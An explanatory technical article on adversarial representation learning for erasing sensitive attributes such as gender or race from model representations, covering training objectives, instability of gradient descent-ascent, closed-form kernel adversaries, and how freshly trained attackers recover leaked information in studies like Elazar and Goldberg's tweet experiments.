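# Optimal and learned adversaries for removing information from representations

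## What does the adversary do in representation-level adversarial training?

Representation-level adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods for removing a chosen piece of information from a model's internal data. Many models first turn each input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and then make predictions from it. To remove information about a person's gender from the representation, a designer can train a second model, the adversary, to predict gender from it, and keep adjusting the first model until the adversary's predictions are poor. Poor predictions may mean that the information is gone, or only that this particular adversary failed to detect it.

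The adversary here only predicts an attribute from the representation and alters nothing. "Adversarial training" also refers to training a model to withstand perturbed inputs or activations, which is a different subject.

The example throughout is the Adult census dataset of 45,222 records, which Edwards and Storkey (2015) used in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year without letting the decision depend on gender. Deleting the gender column is not enough, because a model can still guess gender fairly well from the remaining columns. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give the standard illustration from the United States, where a person's ZIP code is a good clue to their ethnicity. They also give a reason to clean the representation instead of correcting the final decisions.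 A trusted regulator who may see gender can produce the cleaned representation once and give it to a company that may not. The company can then train any model on it, but the model may still depend on gender if the cleaning left information about it.

### The encoder, the predictor and the adversary

The encoder, usually a neural network, turns a person's record x into a representation z. The target predictor uses z to predict the target y, here income, and the adversary uses the same z to predict the sensitive attribute s, here gender. In Edwards and Storkey's experiments, the target predictor was a logistic regression, while the encoder and the adversary were networks with one to three hidden layers.

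Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, write the goal as a constrained problem. With E for the encoder, T for the target predictor and A for the adversary, it is

$$\min_{E}\,\min_{T}\; L_y\big(T(E(x)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{A}\; L_s\big(A(E(x)),\,s\big)\;\ge\;\alpha .$$

L_y and L_s are the average losses on income and on gender, and α is a threshold that the designer picks. The goal is to predict income as well as possible, provided that even the best adversary predicts gender badly. The minimum inside the constraint means that the threshold applies to the best adversary in the permitted class, so a high loss from a weaker adversary is not enough to satisfy it.

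Suppose half the records belong to women, coded as 1, and half to men, coded as 0, and the loss is squared error. An adversary that ignores z and always predicts ½ has a loss of 0.25. Because this constant prediction is always available, the adversary's minimum loss never exceeds 0.25, and a threshold α above that is impossible to meet. Setting α to 0.25 means that no adversary in the class can beat the constant prediction, while setting it to 0.20 allows some leakage, so an adversary may predict gender better than chance.

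Most of the literature works with a weighted form. Write J_y(E) for the lowest loss any target predictor in its class can reach with encoder E, and J_s(E) for the lowest loss any adversary can reach. The encoder then solves

$$\min_{E}\;\; (1-\lambda)\,J_y(E)\;-\;\lambda\,J_s(E),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1 .$$

At λ = 0 the encoder cares only about income, and at λ = 1 only about hiding gender. (The two forms are close relatives but not quite interchangeable: where the trade-off curve between the losses is not convex, some thresholds have no matching λ.)

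Mapping everyone to the same z trivially defeats every adversary, as Edwards and Storkey point out. The income term rules that out. But when income and gender are statistically related, it also creates a conflict that no choice of adversary can remove, because a z that predicts income perfectly reveals something about gender through income alone.

### Where the method came from

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on "predictability minimization", which used adversaries to make the components of a representation independent of one another. The form used today comes from domain adaptation, the problem of training on one kind of data and predicting on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) considered cases such as training on synthetic images, which have many labels, and predicting on real photographs, which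 have none. They trained a "domain classifier" to tell from the representation which source an image came from, and trained the encoder to increase that classifier's loss. If the two sources produce the same distribution of representations, a label predictor trained on the synthetic images has a fair chance of working on the real ones. The domain label plays the role of the sensitive attribute s. Their method uses a layer that reverses the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, and this layer is still common.

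Ganin and Lempitsky noted that the domain classifier's loss estimates how different the two distributions are only if the classifier separates them optimally. Edwards and Storkey, who applied the method to fairness and privacy and also erased text from photographs of faces, called it unrealistic to expect the adversary to reach a global optimum inside the training loop. They instead alternated single gradient steps, one for the adversary and one for the rest of the model. Much of the later debate over gradient and optimal adversaries is about whether that compromise was harmless.

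Work on language models took up the same goal under the name of concept erasure. It usually starts with a finished embedding, the vector that a pretrained language model computes for a text, and the encoder is an extra transformation applied to that vector. For instance, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, remove gender from embeddings of short biographies while keeping profession predictable. According to their survey of the field, linear methods have proofs that cover only linear attackers, while nonlinear methods do better in tests but have limited guarantees, so nobody can be sure whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover.

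### A stand-in for later attackers

The adversary is useful only during training. After that, the concern is the attacker, a new predictor of s that someone trains on representations from the frozen encoder. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, describe the training adversary as a proxy that mimics unknown future adversaries.

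The adversary used in training stands in for a real attacker but is in a weaker position. He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital case in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. A data custodian releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. A participating hospital knows from its own records which of its patients had tubes, so it can train a model on their embeddings and apply it to everyone else's. The hospital can choose the type of model after the release and train it for as long as it likes, while the encoder can no longer change in response. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) had already warned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that later users may recover the protected attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones used to hide it.

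The adversary's own loss during training is therefore weak evidence of erasure, though researchers still use it as evidence. For example, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that the adversary's loss rises and then levels off, and takes this as a sign that the encoder has suppressed the attribute. With the adversarial term switched off, the loss falls sharply instead. This comparison shows that the attribute was easy to predict without the adversarial term, but not that a different predictor, trained from scratch on the final representation, would fail.

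A freshly trained attacker gives much better evidence of removal than a training curve. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, on a network that makes predictions on new tables without retraining. Using census data from Alabama, they trained XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, to recover the sensitive attribute. They scored it by AUC, which for two groups is the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over gender, race and age, the attacker scored 0.783 from the raw columns, 0.746 from the representation of a comparable network trained without an adversary, and 0.542 when the network was trained with an adversary at the heaviest weighting they report. The drop is large, though it is the result of one kind of attacker.

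### Ridge regression and kernels

An adversary whose optimum can be computed exactly has to be a fairly simple predictor, usually some form of ridge regression. Ordinary linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, using the weights that minimize the squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which keeps the solution stable when inputs are nearly duplicates or there are few examples. It can serve as an adversary that predicts gender if gender is coded as 0 or 1. It is appealing because a formula gives the best weights directly, whereas training by gradient steps might stop too early.

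A weighted sum can miss information that a nonlinear function recovers completely. Suppose z is a single number, equal to 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. The best-fitting straight line is flat. It predicts ½ for everybody and has a loss of 0.25, the same as a constant guess. But z² is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman, so squaring z identifies gender without error.

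Kernels get around this. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two representations are. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, is

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that the bandwidth γ controls. Kernel ridge regression keeps the ridge recipe but predicts from similarities to the training examples:

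$$\hat s(z)=b+\sum_{i} a_i\,k(z_i,z).$$

The resulting function can curve. In the example above, it can be high near −1 and +1 and low near 0, so it can identify the women. A formula still gives the best coefficients. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti therefore keep a deep network as the encoder and use kernel ridge regression for both the adversary and the target predictor. They argue that this kind of adversary can be stronger than the shallow networks usually used.

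### Three ways to fail without the information being gone

Learning theory already has a way to separate the causes of an adversary's failure. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet) splits the excess error of any trained predictor into approximation, estimation and optimisation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still organises its review of the field around this split, but calls estimation error "statistical error".

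Applied to an adversary, it goes as follows. Let $\hat R$ be the average loss on the training data and R the loss in the whole population. Let A_tr be the adversary that training actually produced, Â the best one in its class on the training data, A* the best one in the class for the population, and A° the best predictor of any kind. The designer observes $\hat R(A_{tr})$. Protection against every attacker depends on R(A°). The gap between them is

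$$\hat R(A_{tr})-R(A^{\circ})=\underbrace{\hat R(A_{tr})-\hat R(\hat A)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{\hat R(\hat A)-R(A^{*})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(A^{*})-R(A^{\circ})}_{\text{approximation error}} .$$

Anything that raises the adversary's loss looks like successful erasure, including these errors. In ordinary machine learning, the same errors hurt the person who builds the predictor, so that person has good reason to find them.

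Optimisation error is the gap in performance between the trained adversary and the best in its class. Suppose a gradient-trained adversary lags behind a changing encoder and has a loss of 0.24, while the best adversary of the same type would reach 0.15. A required minimum loss of α = 0.20 then appears to be met when it is not. Theorems about adversarial training often assume this error is zero. *FairITR* (2026), on rules that choose medical treatments for individual patients, proves that the decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute at the global optimum of training, which gradient steps may never reach. An optimal adversary has no optimisation error for the current encoder, but requiring one narrows the choice of adversary. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti obtain exact solutions for linear adversaries and describe doing so for deep networks as analytically infeasible.

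Approximation error comes from limits on the adversary's function class. The example with men at 0 and women at ±1 is the extreme case, because even an optimal linear adversary has a loss of 0.25 while the best attacker has a loss of 0. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of earlier concept erasure methods. They tabulate existing methods by the predictors each one protects against, and most entries list a restricted family: linear, quadratic, or a selected kernel. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also describes existing methods as still vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries.

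Estimation error is the least intuitive of the three. The encoder learns from the same examples as the predictor, so it can settle on a representation in which those examples happen to show no pattern while the population still does. This hides leakage, whereas a predictor's usual advantage on its own training data would exaggerate it, which is the safer error. He and colleagues show this with LEACE, a closed-form method that achieves linear guardedness (no linear predictor beats a constant guess) on the data used to fit it. A linear attacker trained to its optimum on that data has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the score provides no information about new patients.

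Solving the adversary exactly removes the optimisation error but not the approximation or estimation error. Choosing a richer class of adversaries doesn't solve both remaining problems because, as Bottou and Bousquet note, larger families of functions have smaller approximation error but higher estimation error. The same three errors affect the attacker that an evaluator trains afterwards. He et al. note that a chance-level score in their own measurements can mean that the attacker failed to exploit a dependence that is there. Sampling noise aside, the 0.542 from the Alabama data is a lower bound on what a better attacker could get.

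## How does a jointly trained adversary work, and why can it be unstable?

Most designers, like Edwards and Storkey, alternate between small updates to the adversary and the encoder rather than solving for the best adversary. This takes little compute, but every change to the encoder also changes the problem the adversary is learning to solve, so the two may never converge.

### One training step

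Training works through the data in small batches. On each batch, the computer calculates the income loss L_y, the gender loss L_s and their gradients. A gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss L rises as each weight increases, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights lowers the loss, and adding it raises the loss. The multiple, η, is the learning rate. With θ_E, θ_T and θ_A for the weights of the encoder, the target predictor and the adversary, one step of gradient descent-ascent is

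$$\theta_T\leftarrow\theta_T-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_T}L_y,\qquad \theta_A\leftarrow\theta_A-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_A}L_s,\qquad \theta_E\leftarrow\theta_E-\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_E}L_y-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_E}L_s\big).$$

The adversary is trained to lower the gender loss, while the encoder is trained to raise it. The adversarial term has weight λ, and the income term has weight 1. In the simultaneous version, all three updates are computed from the weights at the start of the step. In the alternating version, one side updates first, and the other side's gradient is computed using those new weights.

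Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal layer produces all three updates in a single pass. It sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it hands z to the adversary unchanged. On the way back, when the software works out gradients layer by layer from the output to the input, it multiplies whatever comes from the adversary by −λ. Ordinary software for minimizing a loss then trains the adversary to predict gender and the encoder to prevent it. (Some versions differ in a detail: *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* (2025) also multiplies the adversary's own step by λ, which slows the adversary down whenever λ is small.)

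*Domain Adversarial Training: A Game Perspective* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two equations defining the gradient reversal layer are incompatible, because the layer's output equals its input but its derivative is −λ instead of 1. No real function has both properties. The combined update is therefore not the gradient of any single loss, and small enough gradient steps are no longer guaranteed to keep lowering the loss.

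Designers usually raise λ gradually. A common schedule, which *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) applies to brain scans, is

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,$$

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. The aim is to mute the adversary's signal early on, when it is mostly noise. According to *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026), the outcome can be sensitive to this schedule and to the relative capacities of encoder and adversary. In bad cases the adapted model does worse than one with no adaptation at all.

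### The encoder responds to the adversary's current weights

Take an adversary that is a logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum w·z and squashes it into a probability ŝ that the person is a woman. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the representation is

$$\nabla_z L_s=(\hat s-s)\,w .$$

For a woman (s = 1) to whom the adversary gives ŝ = 0.8, the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to her representation is −0.2w. After the reversal, the encoder's update pushes her representation along −w, which would lower ŝ.

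The direction of the adversary's gradient with respect to z comes entirely from w. Suppose z has two coordinates and the adversary currently has w = (1, 0). The gradient then pushes the encoder to change only the first coordinate, even if the second now predicts gender perfectly. It pushes the encoder to change the second coordinate only after later steps have given that coordinate some weight in the adversary, and by then the encoder may have moved the information again.

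The encoder should raise J_s(E), the loss of the best adversary in the weighted objective. It actually raises the loss of the current adversary, which is never lower than J_s(E) and can be much higher, and raising this loss does not necessarily raise J_s(E). If the best adversary is unique and depends smoothly on the encoder, replacing the current weights w with the optimal ones in the expression above gives the exact gradient of J_s(E), so the gradient adversary's error is that it supplies the wrong w.

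### A game with two numbers

Usman, Saenko and Kulis (2017), in *Stable Distribution Alignment Using the Dual of the Adversarial Distance*, illustrate the trouble with a very small problem:

$$\min_x\;\max_y\;xy .$$

In a simplified version of the census example, let x be the difference between the averages for women and men on a one-dimensional representation, and let y be the adversary's weight on that representation. Then xy is the difference between the adversary's average scores for the two groups. The adversary tries to increase xy and the encoder tries to decrease it. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, where there is no gap for the adversary to use.

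Start at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. A simultaneous step replaces x by x − 0.1y and y by y + 0.1x. The first three steps give (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). Squaring and adding the two update rules gives

$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2),$$

so every step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. The pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps and slowly spirals outwards. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but never reverses it. Alternating steps stop the growth, and the pair then circles indefinitely at a distance within 3% of 1.

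Now put a penalty of y²/2 on the adversary's weight, so that the game becomes xy − y²/2. The solution is still (0, 0). The encoder's step is unchanged, while the adversary's becomes y + 0.1(x − y). The two simultaneous updates now multiply (x, y) by the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues both have size √0.91. In the long run, the distance therefore shrinks by a factor of about 0.954 per step. Joint training has become stable, although nobody has solved the adversary to its optimum.

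Solving the penalized adversary exactly gives y = x. The encoder then updates x to x − 0.1x = 0.9x, so x shrinks toward 0 without circling. The table compares these cases and adds extragradient steps, a remedy explained below.

| Updates | Penalty on the adversary | Long-run factor per step | Distance from solution after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | none | 1.005 | 1.28 |
| Alternating | none | 1.000 | 0.99 |
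| Extragradient | none | 0.995 | 0.78 |
| Simultaneous | y²/2 | 0.954 | 0.13 |
| Adversary solved exactly | y²/2 | 0.900 | 0.007 |

Exact solving is the fastest of these methods, but part of the stability often credited to it comes from the penalty. Exact solving is also hard to do without something like a penalty. In the plain xy game, the adversary has no best weight y unless x is exactly 0, because a larger y of the right sign always does better. Ridge regression has a penalty built in, so an experiment that compares an unpenalized gradient adversary with a ridge adversary changes both the solving method and the penalty. A fair comparison would penalize both adversaries. Usman and colleagues take a different approach and rewrite a penalized adversary's maximization as a minimization, so that both sides minimize the same function.

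### How an adversary can do worse than chance

The circling can also bring back a gap that the encoder had almost removed. In the unpenalized game, after 16 simultaneous steps from (1, 0), x is about −0.03, so the gap between women and men has almost vanished. Stopping there would be nearly ideal. But y has grown to 1.08, so the encoder's next step is larger than any before it and moves x further below zero. After 24 steps, x is −0.82 and y is 0.77. The product xy is now −0.63, which is better for the encoder than the value of 0 at the solution because the adversary's scores put the groups in the wrong order. Yet the gap is nearly as wide as at the start.

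The same can happen with a real classifier. Under cross-entropy, an adversary that gives every person's true gender a probability of ½ has a loss of 0.69. If the encoder changes the representations so that the current adversary gives the true gender a probability of only 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. This is a much better result under the encoder's objective, but the representations still encode gender, since reversing the adversary's answers would give nearly every person's gender correctly.

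This does not happen with an optimal adversary, because it would immediately reverse its predictions. A gradient-trained adversary needs several steps to correct its predictions, and the encoder can change back in the meantime.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) describes a related problem for attributes with three categories. If the correct category is 1, adversary predictions of (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same loss because both give category 1 the same probability. The second prediction is uninformative, but the first still favors category 3 over category 2. A training objective for the encoder that uses only the probability of the true label doesn't favor the second prediction over the first.

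Their answer is the maximum-entropy objective. The adversary still learns to predict s in the ordinary way. The encoder stops trying to raise the adversary's loss and tries to make its predictions as uncertain as possible:

$$\min_{\theta_A} L_s,\qquad \min_{\theta_E,\theta_T}\; L_y+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log m-H(q_A(\cdot\mid z))\big].$$

Here q_A(·|z) is the adversary's probability distribution over the m categories, and H is entropy, which is largest when all categories are equally likely. The bracketed term is 0 for a uniform prediction and positive for any other. With two categories, the encoder is penalized as much when the adversary is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right, so the encoder no longer gains anything by pushing the adversary's accuracy below chance. The encoder's adversarial term doesn't use the true value of s, which allows training on records whose sensitive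 attribute is unknown.

The best adversary's predictions must average out to the real shares of the groups, so they cannot be uniform for everybody when the groups differ in size. If two thirds of the records belong to men, the natural aim is an encoder that makes the adversary predict ⅔ for men and ⅓ for women on every record. Roy and Boddeti prove that, if income and gender are independent, the optimal encoder makes the best adversary's predictions uniform, but their proof treats the prediction for each z as a free choice and so leaves out this constraint.

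The objective still depends on the current adversary, whose predictions may have high entropy only because it has learned nothing yet or because its model class is too simple. In the earlier example with women at ±1, the linear adversary's predictions already have maximum entropy.

Roy and Boddeti also argue that the entropy objective is more stable. They built a linear game with one weight each for the encoder, the predictor and the adversary. In their plots, with the predictor's weight held at 0, the other two weights circled the stationary point under the ordinary objective and converged under the entropy objective. With a quadratic adversary, the weights converged under both objectives. The game's four data points all have the same input, x = 1, and cover every combination of labels, so there is nothing to erase and the example is informative only about dynamics.

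It is unclear how much the entropy objective helps on real data. Roy and Boddeti report that a fresh attacker's accuracy on the German credit dataset fell from 80.2% to 72.7%, but a comparison table in Klein and Nabi's *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025), compiled from earlier papers, gives 80% for both objectives. Klein and Nabi still build on the idea with "focal entropy", which encourages confusion mainly among the categories that look most alike, such as similar faces. A trivial change is less likely to confuse the adversary in this way.

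### A limit on the learning rate

Real networks have millions of weights, and their loss functions are curved in ways that xy is not. Acuna and colleagues extend the analysis to them by treating domain-adversarial training as a game with three players. In the original version of the method, each player has its own cost:

- target predictor: L_y
- encoder: L_y − λL_s
- adversary: L_s

They define a solution as a local Nash equilibrium, a set of weights at which no player can lower its own cost by a small change to its own weights alone. They settle for a local equilibrium because finding a global one with gradient methods is unrealistic for deep networks. In erasure, a very different adversary of the same type might still do far better than the one at a local equilibrium, so optimisation error can remain even when training converges perfectly.

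To study training near the equilibrium, we can stack the three players' gradients into one vector v(w), where w now holds all the weights. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow the path given by dw/dt = −v(w). Acuna and colleagues prove that this path leads to the equilibrium from any nearby starting point if the equilibrium is strict (the symmetric part of the matrix of derivatives ∇v is positive definite). Gradient descent only approximates this path. Where the path curves, a straight step along the tangent lands slightly too far out, as in the xy game.

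How large a step is safe depends on the eigenvalues of −∇v at the equilibrium. Each has the form a + ib, where a negative a pulls the weights inwards and b makes them rotate. When rotation is stronger than the pull, their approximate condition is

$$0<\eta<\frac{-2a}{b^2-a^2}.$$

The unpenalized xy game has a = 0 and b = 1, so the upper limit is 0 and no learning rate works. Acuna and colleagues also give a three-weight example with a = −3 and b ≈ 99, where the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.0006. The paper prints 0.0062, which is ten times too large. In ordinary training with a single loss, ∇v is symmetric, so b is 0 and this particular limit never arises.

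Their remedy is to follow the path more accurately. They use the second-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard tool for solving differential equations, which averages the gradient at the current weights with the gradient at the weights an ordinary step would reach.

$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(v(w)+v\big(w-\eta\,v(w)\big)\Big).$$

The limit above disappears at the same level of approximation that produced it, but the method doesn't remove rotation. In the unpenalized xy game, where the true path is a circle, the method follows the circle almost exactly and gets no closer to the solution. It helps when the smooth path leads to an equilibrium but crude steps prevent convergence.

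An extragradient step uses the same look-ahead, but then returns to the starting point and applies only the gradient from the look-ahead position. In the xy game, this moves x and y slowly towards the equilibrium. But Acuna and colleagues derive a learning-rate limit for extragradient too, and it was the weakest method in their experiments.

Those experiments started with handwritten digits. The task was to learn from labeled images in one collection, MNIST, and classify images in another, USPS, which came without labels. After a search over learning rates and other settings, the best accuracies on USPS were:

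| Optimizer | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|
| Extragradient | 86.7% |
| Gradient descent | 90.0% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 93.2% |
| Consensus optimization, another method for games | 93.8% |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | 95.3% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 95.9% |

Extragradient diverged at learning rates above 0.006. Adam, a very common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, diverged above 0.001.

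On VisDA-2017, where a network learns from rendered 3D models and classifies real photographs, Runge–Kutta raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a stronger adaptation method, Runge–Kutta reached 76.4% after 10,500 iterations, while gradient descent with momentum reached 72.9% after 29,500. Each Runge–Kutta iteration took 0.49 seconds instead of 0.26 in a timing test, so training would take about a third less time overall. On Amazon product reviews, average accuracy over twelve pairs of product categories rose from a published 76.3% to 78.1%, and to 78.5% with the fourth-order version.

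These results are good evidence that the optimizer, and not only the objective, limits joint training. They don't test the theory directly, because the theorems assume gradients from the full dataset and a start close to a strict local equilibrium, which is hard to verify in practice. The experiments also measured accuracy on the new domain, not whether a newly trained attacker could recover the domain label, so they don't show whether better optimization improved erasure.

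### Cases where joint training behaves well

Sadeghi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that simultaneous gradient descent has no provable guarantees for adversarial representation learning. Guarantees now exist for some games between neural networks, though not quite for adversarial representation learning. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025), Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating gradient steps converge to an equilibrium with high probability when both players are networks with one hidden layer and enough hidden units. Simultaneous steps can diverge even in games with this structure.

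The theorem requires each player to have its own strongly convex loss term, like y²/2 in the small example. The interaction between the players must be a product of their outputs, and each network must take its inputs from a fixed dataset. An adversary in representation learning takes the encoder's output as its input, which changes throughout training, so the proof does not cover it. The required number of hidden units also grows with the cube of the number of examples, divided by the number of inputs. For the Adult data, with 45,222 records and 14 attributes, that is more than six trillion units before constant factors. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that practitioners often prefer double-loop methods, which bring one player close to its best response before the other moves.

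*Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) also provides evidence for alternating steps. It compares alternating and simultaneous updates, both with momentum, on randomly generated games with 100 and 1,000 dimensions. Alternating updates converged faster throughout, and in two of the three largest games they converged while simultaneous updates diverged. The games were artificial and scaled to meet a theorem's assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how often alternating updates would help a deep encoder.

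The most stable joint training in this recent work is in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, by Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026). They trained a digit classifier against an adversary that searches for the most damaging mixture of ten estimates of how labels depend on images. Over 20 runs at each of three learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, both sides' gradients shrank smoothly, without oscillating. But the encoder stays fixed, and the adversary controls only ten mixture weights and small shifts of the features. These must all stay within set bounds, so they cannot grow without limit as y does in the xy game.

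The same paper includes ordinary domain-adversarial training, with a trainable encoder and a gradient reversal layer, as a baseline. From MNIST to USPS with 100 unlabeled target images per digit, it raised accuracy from 63.4% to 82.0%, but the spread across runs grew from ±1.4 to ±3.9 points. From USPS to MNIST with ten images per digit, accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 60.4% without adaptation. An unstable game would produce this pattern, but so could an adversary with very few target images to learn from.

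## What can a new attacker recover after joint training?

The adversary may still lag behind the encoder when joint training ends, so evaluators discard it and test the finished representation with a new attacker.

### The frozen-encoder test

The evaluator freezes the encoder, computes z for every record, trains an attacker on some of the z values and tests it on the rest. The attacker usually sees neither the original records nor the encoder's weights.

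Evaluators often try several attackers, because one may miss a pattern that another finds. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees and several neural networks on records not used to train the encoder, and reported the highest score among them.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), which introduced the adversarial method LAFTR, uses a frozen encoder for a different purpose. It trains new predictors of the target on the encoder to test whether an ordinary classifier makes fair decisions from the representation. A classifier can do so even when another classifier could recover gender.

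### Elazar and Goldberg's tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) produced the founding result on recovery after joint training in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, by comparing the training adversary's accuracy with a new attacker's.

Elazar and Goldberg took their tweets from two collections. In the first, the writer's race had been predicted from location and wording, and they kept only tweets whose prediction had more than 80% confidence. The second held up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people whose gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over) annotators had looked up. The encoder had to support one of two tasks. The "sentiment" task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the "mention" task was to predict whether it had named another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emoji and the mentions from the tweets beforehand.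 Each experiment had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, balanced so that random guessing would get 50% on both the task and the attribute.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and a gradient reversal layer connected it to the adversary. The adversary and the attacker were identical networks with one hidden layer of 300 units. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% in every setting, but the attackers did better:

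| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of it for gender.

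In the sentiment task, the adversary had an accuracy of 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, and the attacker reached 56.0%. Both had the same architecture and the same training and test tweets, so a limited class of functions cannot explain the gap. The adversary could have scored 56% with different weights, which is direct evidence of optimisation error.

Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether, because of estimation error, the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the encoder had not removed the information even from its own training data. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for race in the sentiment task reached 59.7%. That is higher than the original 56.0% but lower than the 62.2% on the training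 tweets, so there is little sign that the encoder hid race better in the tweets it trained on.

The race labels depended partly on wording, so the text was unusually informative about race, which favored attackers. A different weakness of the gender and age results is that they come from only 436 authors, so an attacker could score well by recognizing individual writing styles unless the split kept each author's tweets together.

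### Larger and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by widening its hidden layer to between 500 and 8,000 units, while keeping the attacker's at 300. For race in the sentiment task, no wider adversary helped, and the attacker's accuracy was between 56.2% and 58.1%. For gender, 8,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, which was higher than with no adversary.

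Increasing the adversarial term's weight, λ, had equally unpredictable effects. At λ = 3, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 60.2%. At λ = 5, the encoder no longer learned the sentiment task.

Using five adversaries with different random starting weights gave the most consistent improvement. It lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With two adversaries, the attacker's accuracy for race was 57.4%, higher than with one, and with ten the sentiment task became impossible to train. Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting the adversary with new weights at intervals, and training it before letting it influence the encoder. Neither did better than the other methods.

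They then made the data more realistic by giving the two racial groups different shares of positive tweets. They kept the attacker's data balanced so that the attacker couldn't score well by predicting sentiment alone. The attacker reached 73.5% without adversarial training, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Wider adversaries left more leakage than the standard one, between 63.8% and 69.4%.

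To locate the leak, Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of a leaky encoder and a better-protected one. An encoder with protected word vectors and a leaky LSTM gave the attacker 67.8% accuracy, while the reverse combination gave 59.3%, so most of the leakage came from the LSTM. Rare words also seemed to contribute, since tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly contained less frequent words than tweets on which the attackers were split. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide the information they carry.

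### What later attackers found

Later work found the same problem in other kinds of data, sometimes with much simpler attackers. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) predicts the age of mice from gene activity while trying to hide their sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the study each sample came from. The adversary was a deep network, kept strong by five updates for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. Logistic regression, trained afterwards on the frozen representation, still recovered considerable information about these attributes, even though the adversary's rising loss had suggested erasure. The regression's accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight increased, but not steadily.

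The paper explains the leakage by possible limits on the adversary's capacity and by attributes correlated with age. Capacity is an unlikely explanation, because a network with hidden layers can approximate anything logistic regression can compute. Poor optimisation is more plausible. Model selection may also have contributed, because the researchers kept the version with the lowest error in predicting age, regardless of how much it leaked.

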